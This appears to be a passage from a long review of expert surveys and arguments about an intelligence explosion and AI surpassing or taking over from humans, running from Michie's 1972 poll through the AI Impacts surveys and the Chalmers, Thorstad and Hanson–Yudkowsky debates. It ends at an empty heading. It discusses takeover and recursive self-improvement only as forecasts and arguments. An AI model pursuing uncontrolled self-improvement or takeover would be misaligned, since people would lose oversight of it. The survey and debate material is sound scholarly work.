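Donald Michie, who led work on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, polled 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972 and published the results in *Nature* the following year. He asked when computers would reach the level of an adult human, and how great the risk was that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered the second question called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Hardly anyone in the field wrote about the subject at the time, which suggests that some researchers who published nothing on the danger still took it seriously when asked.

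In *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (1973), Firschein, Fischler, Coles and Tenenbaum of the Stanford Research Institute asked AI specialists to rate the importance of possible products, such as a robot chauffeur, and to estimate when each would appear. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and may then revise their own. Because the questions were about products people might build and sell, the results don't show what the specialists thought would happen once machines took over the design work.

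The next known poll of an AI audience on human-level machines took place in 2006. Group opinion is unknown for the thirty years in between, which include Solomonoff's model, Vinge's NASA paper and two AI winters. Michie's earlier poll did not ask about an explosion, as far as its published results show. We therefore can't say what share of researchers in 1965 or 1985 had heard Good's argument, or whether those who had heard it thought it wrong, thought it premature, or agreed with it but continued their existing work. The literature from those years is compatible with any of these, and a later survey can't recover the answer because it reaches different people.

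The 2006 poll was informal. At AI@50, a Dartmouth College conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the 1956 workshop, the organisers gave the audience wireless voting devices and asked when computers would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 votes, 41% were for more than fifty years, 41% for never and 18% for within fifty years. This was the most pessimistic result of any of the polls, but the audience included philosophers and students, and some voters might have read "every aspect" as including consciousness.

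Three years later, attendees at another conference were much more optimistic. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How Long Until Human-Level AI?*, surveyed 21 people at the 2009 meeting of the small "artificial general intelligence" community. The median respondent gave even odds that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2040 and that one would do research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. Optimism is unsurprising in that group, but its members doubted that massive funding would help much, especially if it went to only a few approaches.

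Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom were the first to ask several groups the same questions and compare the answers. Their survey, which Müller and Bostrom (2014) published as *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, ran in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people and 170 replied, a response rate of 31%:

- 43 of 88 participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI
- 72 of 111 participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence
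- 26 of 250 members of the Greek AI society
- 29 of the 100 most-cited authors in AI

The survey defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can carry out most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". The median respondent gave a 50% chance that one would exist by 2040. It then asked how likely it was that, once such machines existed, others would "greatly surpass" every human in most professions. The median answer was 10% for within two years and 75% for within thirty. Among the most-cited authors, the medians were 5% and 50%.

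Two-thirds of the sample came from conferences with a special interest in the topic, which is the obvious criticism of the survey. The answers from the hundred most-cited authors are therefore the most interesting part, though only 29 of them replied. Half of the 29 gave at least even odds that machines would greatly surpass people within a generation of matching them. In 2009 the panel's chairs had written of "low likelihood". The two groups were similar in standing, but Müller and Bostrom asked for numbers and set a time limit, and the panel did neither.

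### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

In 2016, Oren Etzioni, who had been on the AAAI panel, made the same criticism of Müller and Bostrom's sample and ran his own poll. AAAI sent it to 193 of its fellows, who are researchers the society has recognized as distinguished, and 80 replied (41%). Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it.

| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share of the 80 fellows |
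|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

He added up the last two rows and reported in *MIT Technology Review* that 92.5% of the fellows thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. According to the article's headline, the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that November. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked only about dates, and a person can think superintelligence is more than 25 years away and still think it dangerous. Russell, who was one of the fellows, had ticked "more than 25 years". Bostrom thought that surveys like his own gave too little weight to late dates. Russell and Bostrom, the two best-known people worried about superintelligence, thus both favored the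 later dates that were supposed to show a lack of worry.

Dafoe and Russell were right about this, and the table supports a stronger point. Three-quarters of the fellows who replied expected superintelligence at some time. They were among the most established people in the field, and Etzioni had chosen them because he considered them the real experts. But the poll doesn't show whether they expected an intelligence explosion, because a fellow who expected superintelligence to come gradually over two centuries would also have ticked "more than 25 years".

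### The AI Impacts surveys

The largest body of evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has asked researchers nearly identical questions since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, which went to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Of about 1,600 people contacted, 352 (21%) replied. The second survey, in 2022, used the same two conferences and drew 738 replies (17%). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third, held in the autumn of 2023, which widened the pool to six publication venues and drew 2,778 replies (15%).

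Survey respondents read a version of the intelligence explosion argument and chose one of five bands of probability for how likely it was to be "broadly correct". According to the argument, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. In less than five years, this feedback loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster".

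Two other questions asked them to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" already existed, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. How likely was dramatically faster technological progress worldwide within two years of that, and within thirty? And how likely was AI vastly better than people at all professions, over the same periods? The median answers were:

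| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Dramatically faster progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Dramatically faster progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than people within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than people within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Each figure is based on 213 to 386 answers, because the organisers assigned questions at random to keep the survey short. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect a rapid acceleration overall but gave it "substantial credence".

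The table looks inconsistent at first sight because the typical researcher gives the argument about even odds, but gives only a 10% chance of vastly superhuman AI two years after machines pass the human level.

The answers differ partly because the questions allow different amounts of time. The argument gives the feedback loop up to five years, while the two questions about faster progress allow two years and thirty years. The medians rise with the time allowed, from 20% within two years to about 50% within five and 80% within thirty, which is sensible and leaves little to explain about the answers on speed.

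The 10% is lower than the 20% because the argument concerns the rate of progress, while the question about vastly better AI concerns the level machines have reached, and a high rate takes time to produce a high level. Suppose the argument is entirely correct, and the pace of progress climbs steadily from its ordinary value to ten times that value over five years. The first two years would then bring about 5.6 years' worth of progress at the ordinary pace (2 + 3.6). Even if the pace jumped tenfold on the first day, two years would bring only twenty years' worth. A researcher who remembered how long AI had taken to make progress might well doubt that this is enough to turn machines that are somewhat better than people into machines that are vastly better.

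The wording also makes the argument easy to accept. The argument is that the loop "could" cause the acceleration, while the other questions are about whether something will happen. It also begins with "if", so a respondent who doubts that AI systems will ever do nearly all research can still agree with it. And because the organisers assigned the questions at random, different medians may come from different respondents.

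The definition of high-level machine intelligence also complicates the results. By the time machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they may have been doing AI research for years. Someone who expects AI research to be among the earlier jobs that machines take over could place much of the explosion before the two-year period starts, and the survey would not capture that part of their view. The period starts earlier under Müller and Bostrom's definition, which requires only that machines can carry out most professions as well as a typical human, yet their respondents also gave 10%.

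Another question in the 2023 survey bears on the software feedback loop that Davidson and colleagues describe, although the organisers did not present it that way. They asked respondents to estimate how much progress AI would have lost if the past decade had seen only half as much of some input. Respondents thought that a slower fall in the cost of computing would have lost the most progress, and that halving "researcher effort" or progress in algorithms would have lost the least. The loop depends on a huge increase in research effort, so it is weaker than it looks if researchers are right that their own effort matters less than cheap computing. The evidence is weak, however. All five inputs seemed to matter a good deal, and so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question.

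### Earlier dates, the same odds

The forecast dates have changed much more than the odds. In 2016 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061. In 2022 the date was 2060 (AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* originally gave 2059, 37 years away, before small corrections to the calculation). In the 2023 survey, which followed the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date was thirteen years earlier, at 2047.

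The fourth survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, continued the trend. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, or 10%. They analysed 1,580 of these after removing people they had invited by mistake. The year for even odds was now 2042. The median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, rose from 5% to 10%.

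The largest of these shifts came between 2022 and 2023, when researchers changed their forecasts of when machines would match people, but their median answers about an intelligence explosion stayed the same. So the doubts that remained in 2023 can't have been mainly about timing. This matters for how we read the AAAI panel, whose only visible reason for comfort was slow progress. It is also possible that many respondents had no settled view and chose the middle of the scale each time, as people often do with an unfamiliar question. A median in the middle band is consistent with either explanation.

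The dates depend on how the question is asked. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the year for even odds was 2116 for the automation of all occupations, nearly seventy years later than for all tasks, though the two events are almost the same. In the fourth survey the gap was still 56 years. The answers also depend on whether people are given a probability and asked for a year, or given a year and asked for a probability. In 2023, even odds of high-level machine intelligence were 17 years away when respondents supplied the year and 34 years away when they supplied the probability. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range for this reason, and suggests saying that full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103. Such a range is closer to what the respondents think than a single date is.

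Their forecasts about AI research already look too slow. In 2023 they expected that a machine would be able to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper by about 2042. In 2026 Chan and colleagues cited an automated system whose paper had passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. The workshop has a lower bar than the conference, so this does not prove the forecast wrong. But Chan and colleagues also mention tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. If anything like that happens, the typical 2023 respondent will have been wrong by more than a decade about the ability the feedback loop depends on.

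### Who answered?

Between 79% and 90% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not reply, and those who did may not be typical. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can do. Other critics have suspected that people who fear AI are more likely to take part, because AI Impacts has ties to the AI safety community.

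AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace defends the method, answers the second suspicion fairly well. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the organisers offered payment to attract people with no special interest. About 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey, so few can have quit because extinction came up. Only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among people who had thought little or very little about the matter, Grace found that the median estimate for extinction or something similar was 5%, the same as for the whole group.

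These checks concern extinction, and nobody seems to have published the same breakdown for the intelligence explosion questions. They also show that few of the respondents were experts on the subject. The figures show how people who write machine learning papers respond to a description of the argument a few lines long. That is useful to anyone who assumed the field regarded the argument as absurd, but it is far from a considered verdict. The people who have seen the most of AI doing AI research may also be missing. Portfolio reports that the organisers of the fourth survey think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the survey draws its names.

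In 2023, many researchers evidently thought that the public was worried about AI for the wrong reasons, but that there was still something to worry about. When Grace and colleagues asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI came from misunderstandings of AI research, about 55% of respondents said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". The 2009 panel had wanted to educate the public for much the same reason. But in the 2023 survey, 70% also wanted society to give more priority to research on AI safety, and between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, put at least a 10% chance on an outcome as bad as human extinction.

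More recently, interviewers and pollsters have asked researchers directly about self-improvement. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on long interviews with 25 leading researchers from universities and the main AI companies. They were divided on whether recursive improvement would lead to an explosion, even though many people already considered the automation of AI research the field's most urgent risk. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had written AI papers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results. The respondents disagreed about whether AI capable of recursive self-improvement already existed. About 26% said it did, 21% expected it within two years, 35% expected it in three to 25 years, and 3% said it would never exist. The sample was small, and the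 poll used a loose definition under which the first system only has to help create its successor.

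## What reasons did leading researchers give for and against the scenario?

Fourteen months before the AAAI panel reported its "overall skepticism", *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for electrical engineers, devoted a special issue to the singularity. *The Singularity, AI and IEEE* (2008), a blog post from that week, lists contributors including Vernor Vinge, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named. Most were sceptical, and unlike the panel they gave their reasons under their own names.

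### The verdicts in IEEE Spectrum, 2008

In *Waiting for the Rapture*, his introduction to the IEEE Spectrum issue, the editor Glenn Zorpette described the singularity as the creed of people who hope to escape death by uploading their minds to computers, and repeated its nickname, "the rapture of the geeks". The science journalist John Horgan argued in *The Consciousness Conundrum*, also in IEEE Spectrum, that the brain is far too complex for anyone to copy in a computer soon. Neuroscientists told him that they did not know how the brain stores a memory, let alone how it produces a conscious mind. One of them, Steven Rose, suspected that genes and hormones do much of the brain's computing. If so, the usual estimates of the brain's computing power, which count only neurons and their connections, could be too low by many orders of magnitude.

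These are good replies to Kurzweil, and Rose's point also counts against Moravec's estimates. They have little bearing on Good's argument, which requires neither a conscious machine nor a copied brain. *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008), which attacked the habit of following exponential growth to its logical conclusion, has little bearing on it either. Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, who study consciousness, thought that people would eventually build a conscious machine. They proposed to test one by asking it to describe a picture concisely, and said that no program came close to passing. Programs now do this routinely, and few people take it as proof of consciousness.

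Brooks addressed Good's question more directly. He held that people are machines, so engineers should in principle be able to build something with human-level intelligence and even emotions. But in *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot* (2008), he denied that powerful AI would come from a sudden "big bang" and thought it was already evolving together with its users. About ten years later, he told the writer Martin Ford that he was not afraid of superintelligence arriving soon, because nobody had built anything nearly as good as an insect. That is a reason to expect an intelligence explosion to start late, but it doesn't show that the explosion would be slow once it began.

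Jeff Hawkins, who had moved from designing handheld computers to developing a theory of the brain, said that machines would never quickly become extremely intelligent by designing one another, because intelligence depends on experience and training as much as on algorithms, and training takes time. Moore was also a sceptic, though he admitted that he could not say exactly why.

Hofstadter took the scenario seriously and disagreed with Kurzweil largely about dates. He told the magazine that he doubted it would happen in the next couple of centuries, and Chalmers cites him as a critic of forecasts based on hardware trends. But he had organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000. In a 2008 interview quoted in Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future*, he said that if Kurzweil's ideas came to pass, "it certainly would spell the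 end of human life".

In the last article of the issue, Vinge argued for a "hard takeoff". The extract that Gizmodo printed describes a research group trying variations of its theory until one experiment works and the result transforms the world within hours. He based his argument on the Slammer worm, malicious code that spread across the internet in minutes in 2003, and on early humans, who changed their surroundings far faster than any other animal could. The worm is weak evidence, since it copied itself without improving. The rise of humans is a more serious precedent, but it took many thousands of years.

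### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Few of the magazine's contributors said which step of Good's reasoning they rejected. Chalmers wrote his 2010 paper partly to make critics do so. The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI of at least human level before long.
2. If there is, AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after.
3. If that exists, superintelligence will follow soon after.

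"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers did not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion almost empty.

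Chalmers's claim is much weaker than Good's or Vinge's. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, and thought it somewhat more likely than not by 2100. Because he allowed so much time, the complaint that AI was progressing slowly in 2010 does not undermine his claim. But his conclusion would also hold if the stages were decades apart, and few people would call that an explosion.

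He had two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and the emulation would behave intelligently. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. The blog post on the *IEEE Spectrum* issue mentions a difficulty for the second argument that comes from a book by the computer scientist Eric Baum. Evolution packed an enormous amount of information into the brain's structure, and even a crude estimate of the computation this took makes the prospects for AI look poor.

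Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued that our own existence is poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because any species that asks how it became intelligent must already have evolved intelligence, however unlikely that was. Chalmers accepted enough of this to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role and rest the premise mainly on emulation, which was one of the few visible concessions in the debate.

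The argument for the second premise is that people can nearly always improve a technology once they have it, as later versions of almost any program show. For the third, Chalmers made Good's reasoning more rigorous. He defined *δ* as the amount by which the first machine to surpass its makers exceeds them in intelligence, and supposed that this machine and each of its successors can create another that is more intelligent than itself by at least *δ*. After enough generations, the machines would exceed any given level of intelligence. This conclusion follows if the supposition is true, and the supposition rests on the proportionality thesis, that design ability increases in proportion to intelligence.

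Chalmers then described three ways an intelligence explosion might fail to happen. There might be no ability that can keep amplifying itself for long. An ability such as programming might do so without raising the abilities people care about. Or an explosion might be possible, but people or machines might choose not to go ahead. Chalmers thought this third obstacle was the most likely, but nearly all his critics concentrated on the first two.

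The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries, which Chalmers classified in his reply. About four endorsed the singularity outright, eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected it. Of the eight AI researchers who contributed, three endorsed it (Marcus Hutter, Ray Kurzweil and Jürgen Schmidhuber), three were sympathetic, and two (Igor Aleksander and Drew McDermott) rejected it. The commentators were far more favourable than the AAAI panel, but the editors had solicited the commentaries, so they are weak evidence of what the field at large thought.

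### Is intelligence one quantity?

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made this objection in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always specific to some range of problems, in some body and environment. The human brain, for example, is specialized for human life. He appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that all problem-solving methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems. If he is right, intelligence is not a general quantity that a machine could increase.

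According to *The Singularity, Again*, a post on a philosophy blog, Ned Block responded to Chalmers's work by suggesting that human intelligence might be a disparate "bag of tricks" that won't explode. Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be centred on people.

Chalmers answered Dennett well by arguing that a measure centred on people still captures something they care about, so an explosion on that measure would matter enormously. His answer to Block is less complete. He had already restated the argument without general intelligence, using one ability that improves itself and others that rise with it. But if the mind really is a collection of separate abilities, an improvement in programming might leave most of the others unchanged. Chalmers admitted that how far abilities rise together is an open question, and analysis alone could not have settled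 it.

Hutter had worked on a more general definition with his student Shane Legg. In 2007 they proposed to score an agent *π* as follows:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−K(*μ*)) · V(*π*, *μ*)

The sum runs over every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simple environments count for more. The result is a single number, and the formula doesn't refer to human beings. The "no free lunch" theorem doesn't apply to this measure, because the theorem gives every possible problem equal weight. Yudkowsky made the same point in reply to Chollet, arguing that the real world is orderly and that brains that evolved to survive on the savannah could also build spacecraft.

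K can't be computed exactly, so nobody can calculate a real system's score. The definition shows that general intelligence is a coherent idea, but it leaves open whether machines' scores would rise quickly. The language models of the 2020s are better evidence than anything either side had at the time. One training method made them better at translation, programming and mathematics together, which counts against the extreme form of Block's suggestion. Their abilities are still uneven, which gives some support to Chollet's point about environments.

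### Shrinking returns

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, collected six objections in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). One was that AI, like other technologies, would meet diminishing returns. Thorstad (2024) gives the fullest version of this objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and disputes only the assumption that growth would then be fast and sustained.

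Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, because the easiest discoveries are made first and the rest are harder. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for each billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields slowed by 15%. Chipmakers kept up with Moore's law between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold. He argues that putting machines in charge of the research would not solve this, because the problems get harder no matter who works on them.

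That much is convincing, but it doesn't settle the matter, as a simple growth model shows. Let *A* be the level of a technology, *S* the research effort that goes into it, and *g* the rate at which *A* grows:

*g* = *k* · *S*^*λ* · *A*^(−*β*)

A positive *β* means that ideas get harder to find as the technology advances. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra research effort helps, and *k* is a constant. With human researchers, *S* grows slowly and *β* slows growth. If the technology is AI that does its own research, *S* rises in proportion to *A*. The equation then becomes *g* = *k* · *A*^(*λ*−*β*), and growth accelerates whenever *λ* is larger than *β*, even though ideas keep getting harder to find. Thorstad's evidence shows that *β* is above zero, but his conclusion requires *β* to be above *λ*.

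But by this test, his own example of Moore's law is among the best cases for accelerating growth. Capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about 21 times. Research productivity fell eighteenfold while the growth rate held steady, so research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of capacity, so *λ* was about five times *β*.

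There are reasons not to rely heavily on that figure. Chips run into physical limits, and Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip also does not double its intelligence. For AI software, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of only 1.2, with an uncertainty range that extends well below one. This dispute is about the size of a ratio, so better data could settle it.

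Thorstad's other argument from data is that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues that found this pattern in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs. For the two games, however, the result depends on the scale used to measure performance. Ratings in chess and Go are logarithmic, so every 400 points of advantage multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. This is the rescaling problem that Chalmers had conceded, and it affects the critics' arguments as much as the advocates'.

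Thorstad makes a stronger argument when he warns against extending growth curves. A well-known 1960 model closely fitted the growth of world population and predicted that the population would be infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the projection he cites has the population levelling off at around 11 billion. Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion follows a similar curve, which doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and reaches infinity at 18. A forecast from such a curve is only as reliable as the evidence that its conditions will last.

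### Limits on what computers can do

Walsh also argued from the theory of computation. For many important problems, every known exact method takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If each extra item doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items. Other problems cannot be solved by any computer, however fast.

McDermott, who taught at Yale, used a version of this argument against Chalmers. He reasoned that if such problems have no fast exact solution, as nearly all computer scientists believe, no method of improving AI can be extended without limit. Muehlhauser and Salamon agreed about the mathematics but denied that it mattered. They argued that an intelligence explosion requires machines that vastly outperform people, who cannot solve these problems exactly either, and that good approximate answers are usually enough to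 do this. McDermott reportedly accepted this reply, making this one of the rare exchanges that ended in agreement.

Selmer Bringsjord argued that a machine limited to ordinary computation can never create a machine of a mathematically more powerful class, so ordinary AI could never lead to superintelligence. Chalmers replied that intelligence varies enormously within a single class. If ordinary computation is enough for mice, apes and Einstein, it may be enough for something well beyond Einstein. Chalmers's reply seems decisive, because Bringsjord's definition of intelligence had little to do with what the argument was about.

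### Can a mind design something it does not understand?

In his article, Horgan raised the old paradox that if our brains were simple enough for us to understand, we would not be clever enough to understand them. Aleksander, who built some of the early hardware for neural networks, used it to object that anyone who wanted to design a system more intelligent than people would first need complete knowledge of themselves and a complete psychology of thinking.

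Chalmers answered that several methods don't require an understanding of intelligence. Researchers could emulate a brain without knowing how it works, then study the copy. Artificial evolution and machine learning might reach intelligence by a route quite unlike the human one. Later events support him, since engineers now train very capable systems whose workings they understand poorly, and improve them by trial and measurement.

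The objection is stronger against seed AI as Yudkowsky first described it, since that design was supposed to work by understanding its own code. But even that machine would not need a full model of itself. A programmer can speed up one part of a large program without keeping the rest in mind, and so could a machine. How much it could improve through such piecemeal changes again depends on returns.

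### From human level to far beyond it

McDermott's main complaint was that Chalmers had given little reason to believe in superintelligence at all. He pointed out that a series of rapidly shrinking gains approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument rules this out because every step is at least as large as *δ*. This reply is logically correct but rather unsatisfying, because the definition of *δ* gives no reason to expect steps of that size.

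McDermott and Chalmers disagreed less than the labels "for" and "against" suggest. McDermott allowed that there might be hundreds of machines more intelligent than any person. He also thought it would be surprising if the lowest level of intelligence that can support a civilisation were the highest level possible. Chalmers added that it would be just as surprising if the limit were only slightly higher. He asked his critics to imagine a being that could do in one second what hundreds of gifted people did in five years on the Manhattan Project. Such a being would be far beyond us, even if none of its thoughts were cleverer than ours. This is his best reply, because it relies only on speed and numbers and so holds even if returns to intelligence are poor.

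The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk and was harsher than McDermott. He complained on the website of IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, that Chalmers would not define his terms and gave no reason for any of his steps. The printed paper does define its terms and give reasons for its steps, but it offers little support for the most important one, the proportionality thesis. Chalmers suggested that a 10% gain in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to a larger gain in the next generation. As evidence, he wrote that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

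Thorstad argues that this example can't show that returns would stay high over a long series of improvements, because it is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when there were plenty of easy discoveries left. He also argues that the example relies on confusing intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers. Judged by his results, Turing's ability was also far above average. Walsh had made a similar distinction between being good at a task and being good at improving one's ability to do it.

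At a talk Chalmers gave in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience offered a parody of Good's argument. A superteacher would be a teacher who surpasses every existing one. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen. Chalmers suggested that the limits of the human brain would soon reduce the gains from better teaching, whereas AI designers can change the AI system itself. That difference is plausible, but it shows that the form of Good's argument is not enough to establish his conclusion, and that one also needs to know something about the particular technology.

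Chalmers considered the proportionality thesis the premise most open to attack, and thought the success of his argument might depend largely on it. He called it "a mild disappointment" that none of the 26 commentaries concentrated on the thesis. The critics spent most of their effort on whether human-level AI is possible, and the thesis went almost unexamined until economists and Thorstad took it up.

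### Experiments, hardware and culture

Chollet also argued that most of human intelligence is outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. A person with an exceptional IQ who grows up without these achieves little. On this view, civilisation as a whole improves itself, and a single machine could no more take over that process than a single scientist could. Two of Chalmers's commentators had made related points in 2012. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield stressed understanding, and the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen stressed the body and its surroundings. Chalmers replied that engineers could provide these things by giving the machine a robot body and a society of other machines, or could simulate them along with the brain.

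This answers the claim that AI without a body or a culture would not be intelligent, but it doesn't answer Hawkins or the part of Chollet's argument about time. A machine with a body has to wait for the world to respond. If a drug trial takes three years, a researcher who thinks a thousand times faster still waits three years for the result. Chalmers acknowledged that emulating the environment would use more resources, but he did not say how this would affect the speed.

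Thorstad makes the point precise with an argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster, however clever the machines become. But a tenfold speedup is about the threshold for the explosion that AI Impacts described in its surveys, so whether one fixed tenth rules out an explosion depends a good deal on the threshold used.

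For AI research itself, the most likely bottleneck is computing power for experiments. Economists use the "elasticity of substitution" to measure how easily thinking can replace it. Suppose computing and researchers begin by contributing equally, and AI multiplies the research workforce by a hundred while the supply of computing stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, clever researchers can largely make up for scarce chips, and research goes about 30 times faster. With an elasticity of 0.5, research goes less than twice as fast, however many researchers are added.

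In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing and research labour, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their first model, the two were good substitutes. Their second model used the same data but accounted for frontier experiments needing more computing as the leading models grow. In that model, computing and labour were strong complements, so a shortage of either limits how much the other can contribute.

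The disagreement is about whether experiments on small models are useful enough. If researchers can learn what they need from them, a huge workforce of AI researchers could make rapid progress on existing chips. If many discoveries can only be made at full scale, the workforce would spend most of its time waiting. The researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, who thought cheap computing had mattered more than their own effort, would presumably lean towards the second view. Four companies over ten years are a small sample, and none of the data come from a time when AI did most of the research.

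### Hanson and Yudkowsky on who would pull ahead

Robin Hanson agreed with the advocates that growth could become extremely fast, but he expected it to happen across the whole economy. By his estimates, the number of human foragers doubled roughly every hundred thousand years, the farming population every thousand years, and the industrial economy about every fifteen years. Each change of era made growth between 60 and 100 times faster, and another change of that size would cut the doubling time to two or three months. In *Economics of the singularity*, his contribution to the *IEEE Spectrum* issue, Hanson (2008) pictured the workers of such an economy as "brainy bugbots" packed into skyscrapers by the billion.

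This led Hanson to complain that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting. He argued that humanity has been getting more capable for a hundred thousand years and that average IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade. If such trends continue and speed up, he said, no special argument is needed to expect superintelligence within centuries. Chalmers answered that three points a decade makes only 90 points in 300 years, well short of the gap between a mouse and a person. He added that Hanson had given no reason to expect the enormous acceleration his case required. Hanson could point to the pattern of past eras, but it includes only two transitions, which is little evidence for predicting a third.

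Hanson had a longer argument with Yudkowsky in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they then shared. Yudkowsky thought that a single project could go from obscurity to overwhelming power in weeks or even hours. Once its AI could improve itself, he argued, the project would no longer need the rest of the world's knowledge, and its lead would grow with every improvement. His main evidence was that chimpanzee and human brains have much the same design, yet a fairly small number of changes made humans able to go to the moon.

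Hanson replied that nothing in economic history looks like this. Even the farming and industrial revolutions did not let one small group outgrow everyone else, because useful ideas spread and firms buy from one another what they don't make themselves. He expected a capable AI to need vast knowledge and many specialised tools, which no team could produce alone. He thought Yudkowsky's scenario depended on some great insight into the architecture of minds, and he saw little sign that insights of that size exist.

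The argument resumed in 2017 over AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go purely by playing against itself. In three days it became stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky saw it as a simple design that had overtaken centuries of accumulated human knowledge. Hanson answered that Go is one narrow game with fixed rules, so the result is little evidence of how many parts a general intelligence needs.

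The leading AI systems now come from several companies that stay fairly close to one another, copy one another's methods and depend on a worldwide supply of chips, much as Hanson would have expected. But the systems got their broad abilities from a few general learning methods applied at very large scale rather than from many specialised modules, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view. Neither observation settles the original question of what happens to a small lead once machines do most of the work of extending it. Yudkowsky argued mostly from human evolution and Hanson mostly from economic growth, and neither could show that his precedent was the right one to use.

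### Established researchers who took the scenario seriously

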